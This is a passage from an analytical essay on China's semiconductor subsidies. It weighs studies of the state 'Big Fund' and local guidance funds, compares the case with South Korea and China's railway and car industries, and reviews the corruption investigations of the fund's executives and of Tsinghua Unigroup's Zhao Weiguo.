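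The most favourable result concerns total factor productivity, the output a company gets from a given amount of labour and capital. *"Corner Overtaking"* (2024) reports that the Big Fund raised productivity significantly, especially in small and poorly governed companies. The paper measures the effect from the fund's creation in 2014. By 2016, according to Luo and colleagues, 16 provinces and cities had also set up industry funds, worth 350 billion yuan in total. Some of the gain attributed to the Big Fund may therefore have come from local money.

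Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Picking Winners?*, a study of subsidies across all industries. Since 2007, companies listed in China have had to disclose the cash subsidies they receive and usually the reason for each. The total rose from $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018. The researchers used a language model to sort the payments by purpose and compared them with each company's productivity. Less productive companies received more, and their productivity then grew more slowly. Even subsidies for research or new equipment did not raise productivity. The clearest gain was in employment, which suggests that officials often used the money to protect jobs.

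These results don't refute the Chinese studies. Branstetter and colleagues counted only cash payments, not shares bought by the state, and they describe their analysis as largely descriptive. Even a low return target gives a fund manager a reason to avoid weak companies, and a city official handing out grants may have no such reason. The contrast therefore lends some support to the Big Fund's design, at least as a way of choosing companies.

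Patents can also rise while productivity falls. Howell (2017), in *Picking 'winners' in China*, found that subsidies promoted innovation in high-technology industries but lowered companies' economic performance. Companies can also adjust their accounts to meet a standard. Branstetter and colleagues describe research on a tax cut for companies whose research spending passed a threshold, which found that relabelled expenses made up a substantial part of the reported spending. Amsden's export standard was harder to meet through accounting changes alone.

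Whether China's spending on chips is unusually high depends on what it is compared with. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) measured support for chipmaking across countries and found that China's was substantial but not exceptional for the size of its market. The OECD's high figure for SMIC's subsidies relative to its revenue can also be correct, since SMIC's revenue was small and China's market is very large. Market size is the better basis for judging how heavily China intervenes, while comparing subsidies with revenue is more useful for judging how far a particular chipmaker depends on the state.

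### How guidance funds work in practice

The Big Fund is one of many guidance funds. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia 2023) studied 1,849 of them across all industries, using a commercial database and interviews with five people in Beijing. Together the funds aimed to raise 10.18 trillion yuan. By 2021, only 26 percent had reached their target, and only 34 percent had made any investment.

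Local politics explains part of this. An official can win credit for announcing a large fund but may leave before it invests anything, and a successor would rather start a new one. In 2016 the city of Guiyang helped set up a fund for big data, backed by the provincial Party secretary, Chen Min'er. Chen moved to another post in July 2017, and Wei and colleagues found no record of any investment by the fund up to 2021. Some officials also held back from investing because a loss could bring an accusation of mismanaging state assets, a form of discipline that punishes risk more than poor judgment.

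The official method for grading guidance funds, issued in 2018, bases half of a fund's grade while it is investing on "policy performance", which includes how much outside capital it attracts and whether the money goes to approved sectors. The rest depends on management and credit records. Financial results, including those of the companies the fund has backed, count only when the fund is winding up, and then for 20 percent. So for most of its life, a fund can earn a good grade by investing in approved sectors, whatever the companies do with the money.

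Governments sometimes take money back. In 2021 Shenzhen closed 19 sub-funds and reclaimed 5.72 billion yuan, but it did so because the funds were inactive, which is much easier to prove than a bad choice of company.

Wei and colleagues count the Big Fund among the successes. It raised more than its Phase I target of 120 billion yuan, and they cite a brokerage's figure of a 125 percent return between 2014 and 2019 on 31.3 billion yuan invested in 19 listed companies. That investment was less than a quarter of Phase I's capital, and the figure excludes the unlisted factories that took much of the rest.

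### Paper tigers

The political economist Douglas Fuller used the term "paper tiger" for a state-favoured firm whose technical reputation exceeds its ability. Fuller's explanation starts with local officials, whose careers depend on investment and growth. A new factory brings both immediately, while improving its products takes years and may benefit the official's successor.

Harjani (2024), in *Institutional Challenges for China's Chip Industry*, asks why Japan, South Korea and Taiwan mastered advanced chipmaking when China, a larger and more powerful state, did not. Harjani mainly blames the state, which dominates the Chinese industry but is itself divided, and argues that American restrictions are not enough to explain the failure. Ministries and local governments can each bend a policy to their own interests, and no single body has authority over the rest, so well-connected firms receive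 too much of the money. As evidence, Harjani cites an industry estimate that almost 70 percent of the Big Fund's investments went to manufacturing and packaging, where results come faster than in design or basic technology.

The comparison doesn't support the argument very well. Harjani classes South Korea's chip industry as dominated by private companies, Taiwan's as mixed and Japan's as dominated by the state. If Japan could succeed under state dominance, that feature alone can't explain China's difficulties. The labels also describe recent conditions. Harjani acknowledges that the state dominated the industry in South Korea and Taiwan at first, in the 1970s and 1980s, when they were catching up as China is trying to do now.

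The division of authority is a better explanation than state ownership. It would account for money going to politically useful projects, and it is compatible with the success of state-led programmes elsewhere. But the case for it is based on a few conspicuous failures. It can't be tested with the statistical studies, because their samples of healthy listed companies leave out most of the projects that might count as politically useful. Harjani also saw signs in 2023 that Beijing was rethinking large-scale funding, but the month after the paper appeared, the state set up Phase III, the largest round so far.

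### Rivalry between cities

Ho (2025), in *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, accepts that the system is divided but thinks the division has helped. Local officials are also responsible for their area's economy, so each city supports its own chip companies, often in open competition with other cities. This is wasteful because many weak firms use subsidies to expand and push prices down, but low prices also force every firm to cut costs. Subsidies for phones, electric cars and AI servers add to the demand for chips, and manufacturers learn to produce chips more cheaply as they make more of them. The strongest firms gain market share, and the central government then adopts them as national champions.

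Ho's main examples are the memory makers CXMT in Hefei and YMTC in Wuhan. Ho judges that YMTC has reached the world frontier in flash memory and that CXMT is catching up quickly in the memory that AI systems need. Any explanation of why state money fails in Chinese chipmaking has to account for both companies.

It is less clear that rivalry between cities produced them. In *从长鑫科技看地方国资硬科技产业培育*, Li Ziyan (2026), an analyst at the Chinese rating agency Dagong, attributes much of CXMT's rise to more than ten years of support from Hefei. The city kept investing through downturns in the memory market, when a commercial investor might have stopped. It was the largest investor but left control to the company's managers. It judged its own fund managers over long periods and protected them when they made honest mistakes. CXMT listed in Shanghai on 27 July 2026 and raised more money than any previous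 company on the STAR Market.

This looks more like patience than competition. Li Ziyan doubts that other places can easily copy it, because Hefei had strong public finances, an existing industrial base and a professional investment team. Luo and colleagues list YMTC among the Big Fund's Phase I investments, so it was not purely a local project. Both companies also had to compete with Samsung, SK Hynix and other foreign producers. Memory chips are fairly standard, so buyers can compare price and quality, and foreign competition may have revealed more about how well the two companies performed than competition from other Chinese cities did.

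Hefei's approach also fits poorly with the performance-standard argument. Memory prices swing so widely that a rule against funding loss-making firms could have put CXMT out of business in a bad year. A technical standard, such as yield or chip density, would have been safer than a financial one. Until the results are known, tolerating failure without any such standard is hard to distinguish from wasting more money on a failing firm.

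Ho's examples are also all firms that succeeded. Ho does not count those that failed or what they cost, which would be needed to show that rivalry selects strong firms at an acceptable cost. Some evidence suggests that local money can help consolidate an industry. Nie and Li (2025), in *寓合作于竞争*, studied guidance funds in all industries from 2004 to 2022 and found that the funds' investments outside their home regions brought markets in different cities closer together, partly through mergers, which at least give weak companies a way to exit.

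### Railways, cars and the missing pilot agency

Chen and Tang disagree with Ho about the value of local freedom. They compare high-speed rail, where China caught up, with conventional cars, where it long did not, and attribute the difference to whether each industry had a strong pilot agency.

In rail, the Ministry of Railways took purchasing away from its regional bureaus and became the only buyer. Foreign companies could sell trains in China only through joint ventures with local manufacturers. The ministry checked whether the Chinese partner had mastered the technology and refused to pay if it had not. Because several foreign suppliers wanted the contracts, the ministry could bargain hard. In the deal with Siemens, the price of a train fell from 350 million to 250 million yuan, and the technology fee fell from €390 million to €80 million. Three Chinese plants competed for orders on technical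 criteria and had a net profit margin of about 15 percent to pay for research.

This is very close to Amsden's model. The ministry set a result it could check, tied payment to it and kept more than one supplier competing. The programme was a weaker example of discipline within the bureaucracy. A Beijing court convicted Liu Zhijun, the minister who led it, of bribery and abuse of power in 2013, which suggests that an agency powerful enough to discipline companies may itself lack oversight.

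Responsibility for the car industry passed between an industry association, a state company and junior departments of ministries. Local governments ignored the central plan to concentrate production, and the city of Wuhu set up the carmaker Chery in secret. China had about 120 carmakers between 1994 and 2014. In 2001, 60 percent of them made fewer than 5,000 vehicles a year, too few to pay for much research. Foreign companies still supplied about 80 percent of China's engine market by value between 2004 and 2013. Localities competed with one another a great deal, but for two decades this produced mostly small firms with old technology.

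Chen and Tang limit this verdict to petrol and diesel cars, and they name the electric carmaker BYD among China's world leaders. Two cases can't prove that a pilot agency is necessary. The car industry's later success suggests that a fragmented system can do well when the technology changes and the old leaders lose their advantage.

Chen and Tang do not examine chips, so applying their argument to the Big Fund is an inference. The chip industry's institutions look more like those of the car industry. The State Council created a coordinating group for chips under a vice premier in 2014, but Harjani reports that later groups for manufacturing and for science had overlapping tasks, and that it is unclear which would settle a dispute. By Chen and Tang's reasoning, the chip industry should therefore have done badly, which is roughly true of advanced logic chips but not of memory chips.

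A chip ministry modelled on the railway ministry would also have less power than the original. Chips have many buyers, most of them companies that need good parts to sell their own products. Several foreign firms competed to sell China trains, but China cannot buy EUV machines at all. Payment by result is the part of the rail model that would transfer. The Big Fund could release capital in stages, as a factory reached an agreed yield or a toolmaker passed a customer's tests, though none of these studies reports that it has done so.

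### Can competition replace performance standards?

Case studies and statistics both indicate that more money does not by itself produce better companies, but the evidence is mixed on whether state money goes to capable firms. Harjani expects it to flow to firms with more reputation than ability, and Branstetter and colleagues found something similar for cash subsidies. The Big Fund's listed investments, however, look much healthier. Most likely, the fund chose well among companies with a public record and took its worst risks on unlisted ones.

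The state would have less need to set its own standards if markets separated good chipmakers from bad ones, but markets can do this only if firms suffer when they fail to compete. When a city keeps funding an uncompetitive factory, it shields that factory from low prices, which then hurt better firms that have no such protection. Ho reports that the central government is now encouraging mergers and coordinated prices to prevent price wars. Mergers may remove weak firms, but coordinated prices protect them and take away the competitive pressure on which Ho's argument depends.

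Competition for capital may be weakening too. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026) found in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* that government venture capital has grown rapidly in all industries since 2014, gradually outpacing private venture capital. When private investors are scarcer, a company turned down by one government fund is more likely to try another, and fewer people with their own money at stake have judged its technology.

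In rail, plants competed to meet standards set by the ministry, which paid only for results. Chinese chipmakers face similar competitive pressure in memory, from foreign rivals, and to some extent in mature chips, where China has many manufacturers. They face the least in advanced logic, where SMIC has no domestic equal, so a state standard would matter most there.

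## The disciplinary and court record

Performance standards depend on officials applying them honestly. In July 2022 China's anti-corruption authorities began investigating the people who had run the Big Fund since its creation. Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China's Scandal-Struck Chip Industry 'Big Fund'* (2022) reported that at least six current and former executives of the fund and its management company, Sino IC Capital, were under investigation by 10 August.

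### The investigations of 2022

In a Chinese corruption case, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Communist Party's watchdog, first announces that it suspects someone of "serious violations of discipline and laws". The Party may then expel that person, prosecutors may bring charges, and a court may convict.

Lu Jun, the former banker who ran Sino IC Capital from 2014 until late 2020, came under investigation in mid-July 2022. On 19 January 2023 the commission announced that the Party had expelled Lu for taking bribes, embezzling funds and abusing power. According to Cao's *Former China chip fund executive expelled from Communist Party for bribery, graft*, the commission found that Lu had taken gifts that might have influenced official decisions and, for "personal enjoyment", had purchased and fitted out properties belonging to the company. The case then went to prosecutors,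 who had not yet decided whether to bring charges when Caixin's *Ex-Manager of China's Semiconductor 'Big Fund' Handed Over to Prosecutors* (2023) appeared.

The investigation of Ding Wenwu, the fund's president, began on 30 July 2022. On 9 August the commission named three more people from Sino IC Capital: Du Yang, Yang Zhengfan and Liu Yang. Yang Zhengfan was also on the board of Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment, a listed toolmaker. The South China Morning Post's *Three more China chip fund executives caught in corruption probe* notes that stock-market listings of state-backed chip companies had made founders and some fund executives rich.

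The industry minister, Xiao Yaqing, came under investigation on 28 July. His ministry was one of the fund's two sponsors, but no published finding connects his case to the fund, and he became minister only in July 2020, after the fund had raised its first two phases. According to China Daily's *Ex-minister expelled from Party, dismissed from post* (2022), the authorities expelled him from the Party in December 2022, removed him from public office, and ordered his demotion and retirement. These were disciplinary penalties and did not amount to a criminal conviction.

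| Person | Post | Investigation | Party expulsion | Charge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu Jun | Former head, Sino IC Capital | July 2022 | January 2023 | Date not known; awaiting trial in 2026 | None known |
| Ding Wenwu | President, Big Fund | July 2022 | Not known | Date not known; awaiting trial in 2026 | None known |
| Wang Wenzhong | Partner at a Big Fund sub-fund | July 2022 | Not known | Not known | None known |
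| Du Yang, Yang Zhengfan, Liu Yang | Current and former managers, Sino IC Capital | August 2022 | Not known | Not known | None known |
| Ren Kai | Vice-president, Sino IC Capital | September 2022 | Not known | Not known | None known |
| Xiao Yaqing | Industry minister | July 2022 | December 2022 | None known | None known |
| Zhao Weiguo | Former chairman, Tsinghua Unigroup | July 2022 | Not known | 2023 | Guilty, May 2025 |

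China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026), a digest of Caixin's reporting, is the latest source on Lu and Ding and describes both as awaiting trial more than three years after the investigations began.

The notices contain little information about the fund's investments. The published findings on Lu don't name a company that paid a bribe or an investment that a bribe secured, and as of August 2022 the authorities had not confirmed any link between the cases. Lu may have taken bribes for decisions worth billions of yuan or mainly used company property for personal benefit.

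The number of cases also doesn't measure how much corruption there was, because the Party decides in private whom to pursue. An industry may have few cases because it has little corruption or because powerful people protect it.

### Tsinghua Unigroup

Only one of these cases has a published verdict, and it concerns Tsinghua Unigroup, a company that the fund backed. Unigroup was founded in 1988 to commercialise Tsinghua University's research. Zhao Weiguo, an entrepreneur with interests in property and infrastructure, bought a large stake through a private company in 2009 and became chairman a year later, according to Xiao Lin in *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence*. The university kept a majority stake.

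Zhao took Unigroup into chips by buying other companies. In 2013 it paid $1.78 billion for Spreadtrum, a Chinese designer of phone chips listed on Nasdaq, and a year later it bought Spreadtrum's rival RDA Microelectronics. In 2015 it spent about $2.3 billion on 51 percent of the network-equipment maker H3C and on Hewlett-Packard's server and storage businesses in China. The United States blocked its attempts to buy the memory maker Micron and the disk-drive maker Western Digital, and its bids for Taiwanese packaging companies also failed on security grounds. Zhao also hoped at one point to buy TSMC.

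In 2016 Unigroup founded the memory maker YMTC, largely with state money. Shuli Ren, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times, reports that the Big Fund supplied 49 percent of YMTC's initial capital and Unigroup 13 percent, yet the fund did not control the company. Unigroup reportedly received 150 billion yuan from China Development Bank and the Big Fund in 2017. That is more than Phase I's total capital, so much of it must have come from the bank. The figure was probably a limit on future financing rather than cash.

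Unigroup's assets grew from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019, according to Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025). At its peak it had 286 subsidiaries, and its net debt was 125 percent of its equity. Ren argues that state investment encourages this kind of borrowing because lenders take it as a stamp of approval. Unigroup first defaulted on a bond in November 2020, when it owed more than 200 billion yuan. It entered bankruptcy restructuring in 2021, and a government-led consortium took it over in 2022.

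This takeover is the closest Chinese parallel on record to the discipline Amsden described in South Korea. But a missed bond payment triggered it, and nothing in the public record suggests that the fund or the bank had held Zhao to a technical standard.

On 14 May 2025 a court in the city of Jilin sentenced Zhao to death with a two-year reprieve. Cui (2025), in *Chip-making company head sentenced to death for embezzlement*, sets out what the court found:

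- From 2018 to 2021, Zhao conspired with an associate, Li Luyuan, so that a company Li controlled could buy cheaply properties that Unigroup should have bought. The two took state assets worth more than 470 million yuan.
- From 2014 to 2021, Zhao gave profitable business to Li and others, or bought construction and management services from their companies at inflated prices. This cost the state more than 890 million yuan.
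- In 2019, Zhao had a listed company lease projects to a company Li managed at far below the market price, which cost the listed company more than 46 million yuan.

The court suspended the death sentence because Zhao had confessed, disclosed crimes that investigators did not know about and returned the embezzled assets. If Zhao commits no further crime during the reprieve, the sentence becomes life imprisonment, according to The Standard's *China hands Tsinghua Unigroup former chair suspended death sentence*. Xiao Lin thinks Zhao could be released after as little as 15 years.

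The three sums add up to about 1.4 billion yuan, less than 1 percent of what Unigroup owed when it defaulted. The collapse came from years of buying companies with borrowed money, and the theft was too small to explain it. The court punished Zhao for the theft, but no published finding holds any official responsible for financing the acquisitions.

The authorities may have had other reasons to pursue Zhao, who had publicly alleged in December 2021 that the restructuring plan meant a loss of 73.4 billion yuan in state assets. That doesn't make the verdict wrong, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating the case as routine law enforcement.

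The Big Fund deserves some credit for not investing in HSMC, a Wuhan chipmaker that failed. HSMC's founders promised in 2017 to build a foundry costing about 128 billion yuan, and later hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, to run it. The public money came from Wuhan's Dongxihu district, while the private majority shareholder failed to pay in the capital it had promised. The district took over HSMC in late 2020, and the company dismissed its staff early the next year without ever starting production.

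### Weak oversight or a state that punishes its own?

The dates suggest that oversight was weak. Zhao's offences went on for seven years, and Lu left Sino IC Capital well over a year before investigators acted. Advisor Perspectives' *China plans to inject $1.9 billion into top memory chipmaker* (2023) reports that the fund did not disclose its investment standards, which some analysts said undercut accountability. Without published standards, a company that the fund turned down could not show that a worse one had received the money. To keep politics out of investment decisions, a rule barred the fund's sponsors from its daily operations, which probably also made misconduct harder for them to notice.

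On the other hand, the authorities investigated the fund's president, the former head of its management company and a serving minister. Ren calls the minister, Xiao Yaqing, the most senior sitting cabinet official to face a disciplinary investigation in almost four years. A state that these people had captured would have protected them, so the investigations are good evidence that Beijing can punish powerful people in the industry.

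Both accounts can be true, since a state can supervise badly for years and then punish severely. But bureaucratic discipline also includes withdrawing support from firms that fail, and the cases contain almost no evidence of that. The published findings concern bribes, embezzlement and favours, and none is about an official who kept paying a company after it had missed a technical goal.

Harsh punishment for graft might even make it harder to withdraw support. Wei, Ang and Jia found that some officials who ran guidance funds already feared accusations of mismanaging state assets. Selling a bad investment puts a loss on the books that an official may have to explain, and keeping the shares delays this.

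### New managers and a new phase

The Big Fund's activity slowed during the investigations but did not stop for long. By early March 2023, Phase II had invested about 13 billion yuan in YMTC for a 12.24 percent stake. Later that year, the fund put about $2 billion into Changxin Xinqiao, another memory company, according to Inquirer's *China's semiconductor state fund invests $2B in memory chip firm*.

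In March 2023, DigiTimes described the fund as shifting from companies that had already had some success to those that still needed financial support. The shift makes sense for a fund with limited capital, because a successful company can raise money elsewhere. It also nearly reverses the South Korean rule, under which success earned a group more support. Failing companies need money too, so the fund can't use need alone to decide which ones to back.

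Zhang Xin, a senior inspector in the industry ministry's planning department, replaced Ding as president in March 2023, according to Caixin's *China's Scandal-Plagued Semiconductor 'Big Fund' Gets New Chief* (2023). The Strategist's *China strengthens state direction in latest semiconductor-industry push* (2024) takes the appointment as a sign that Beijing will rely more on technocrats who know the industry. But Ding had also come from the ministry, where he ran the electronics department.

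The Strategist also describes more central control in Phase III, "probably" to prevent further wrongdoing, and says a national science and technology commission now coordinates strategy. The shareholder list is weaker evidence of tighter central control. The Ministry of Finance holds 17.4 percent of Phase III, according to TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024), whereas it supplied about a quarter of Phase I's capital. State entities owned all of Phase I as well, which did not prevent the scandals.

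Phase III made a more promising change by investing through separate sub-funds. TrendForce reports that Guotou Jixin, which leads Phase III's work on equipment and materials, has been the most active sub-fund, while Huaxin Dingxin has disclosed only two investments in packaging and chip designs. An arm of the state investment group SDIC manages Guotou Jixin, so Sino IC Capital no longer makes all the investments. The Ministry of Finance could now compare two managers and give more money to the better one, although it hasn't said it will.

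China Policy's *nudging private investment toward chip self-sufficiency amid corruption and market concerns* summarises the argument of Caixin's editorial writers, who blame the corruption on bad internal incentives. They recommend that the fund change how it evaluates and pays its staff, hire from the market and take more risk. More control from above would not by itself do any of this, and it could make managers more cautious.

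### Why the fund is selling shares

The Big Fund began selling its earlier holdings before 2022 and has sold many of them since the investigations. Wei (2023) reported in *China's 'Big Fund' to Recommence Paring Chip Stocks After Difficult Year* that sales would resume as Phase I neared the end of its payback period. In 2025, Phase I cut its stake in the toolmaker Naura to under 5 percent. That November, it announced plans to sell up to 3 percent of Piotech, another toolmaker, for about 2.6 billion yuan, according to Wei (2025) in *China's Big Fund Plans USD421 Million Sell-Off in Chip Firms Piotech, Yandong*.

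These sales do not look like punishment for poor performance. If they were, the fund would sell its weakest companies first and then stop supporting them, but Naura is China's largest maker of chip tools, and Phase III has put 450 million yuan into a spin-off from Piotech. In June 2026, the month of the SMIC share swap, the fund's stake in the packaging company Tongfu Microelectronics fell to 5.00 percent, from 11.72 percent before the reductions began. 每日经济新闻's *通富微电：持股5%以上股东产业基金持股比例降至5%以下* (2026) attributes the fall to the fund's own management needs and dilution from an employee share scheme, not to Tongfu's results.

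Anlogic, a chip designer, is the best candidate for a company that the fund punished for poor results. It expected to lose between 230 and 280 million yuan in 2025, and its revenue was falling. In February 2026 the fund announced that it would sell up to 2 percentage points of its 5.73 percent stake. The sale may have been a response to Anlogic's results, but the fund was selling shares in several other chip companies at about the same time and would keep most of its Anlogic stake. Caixin's *China's 'Big Fund' Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026) attributes the year's sales to the fund's earlier phases reaching their exit stage.

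The sales therefore look mostly like a way to recover money and take profits. They are a mild sanction at most, because selling existing shares takes no cash out of the company. With a planned exit, managers at least know that the state won't hold its shares forever, but the deadline is the same for good companies and bad ones.

### Corruption and industrial success

Corruption does not necessarily prevent industrial success. In 1996 a South Korean court convicted two former presidents, Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, of taking bribes from the country's big business groups. Samsung, one of the groups that paid, had become the world's largest DRAM maker while Roh was in office. China built its high-speed railways under Liu Zhijun, the minister later convicted of bribery. According to Macau Daily Times' *Rail chief ally Ding given jail, USD400m fine in graft case* (2014), a Beijing court sentenced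 Liu's ally Ding Yuxin in December 2014 to 20 years in prison and a fine of 2.5 billion yuan, then the largest in Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign.

These cases show that corruption among the Big Fund's managers is not enough to prove that the fund failed, though they don't show that corruption is harmless. A South Korean business group that had paid the president still had to sell its products abroad, and the railway ministry still refused to pay for technology that its Chinese suppliers had not mastered. Companies could not easily avoid those requirements through bribery, even when it won them contracts and favours. Even so, the official inquiry into the 2011 Wenzhou train collision, which killed 40 people, blamed badly designed signalling equipment that the ministry had allowed into use without proper checks.

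YMTC is a similar case within the chip industry. Unigroup founded it during the years of Zhao's crimes, and it still became a serious competitor in flash memory, where customers could compare its chips with Samsung's. Corruption would be more dangerous in advanced logic and some equipment, where Chinese buyers have little choice. If a bribe led the fund to back the wrong company there, that company could keep selling its products for years.
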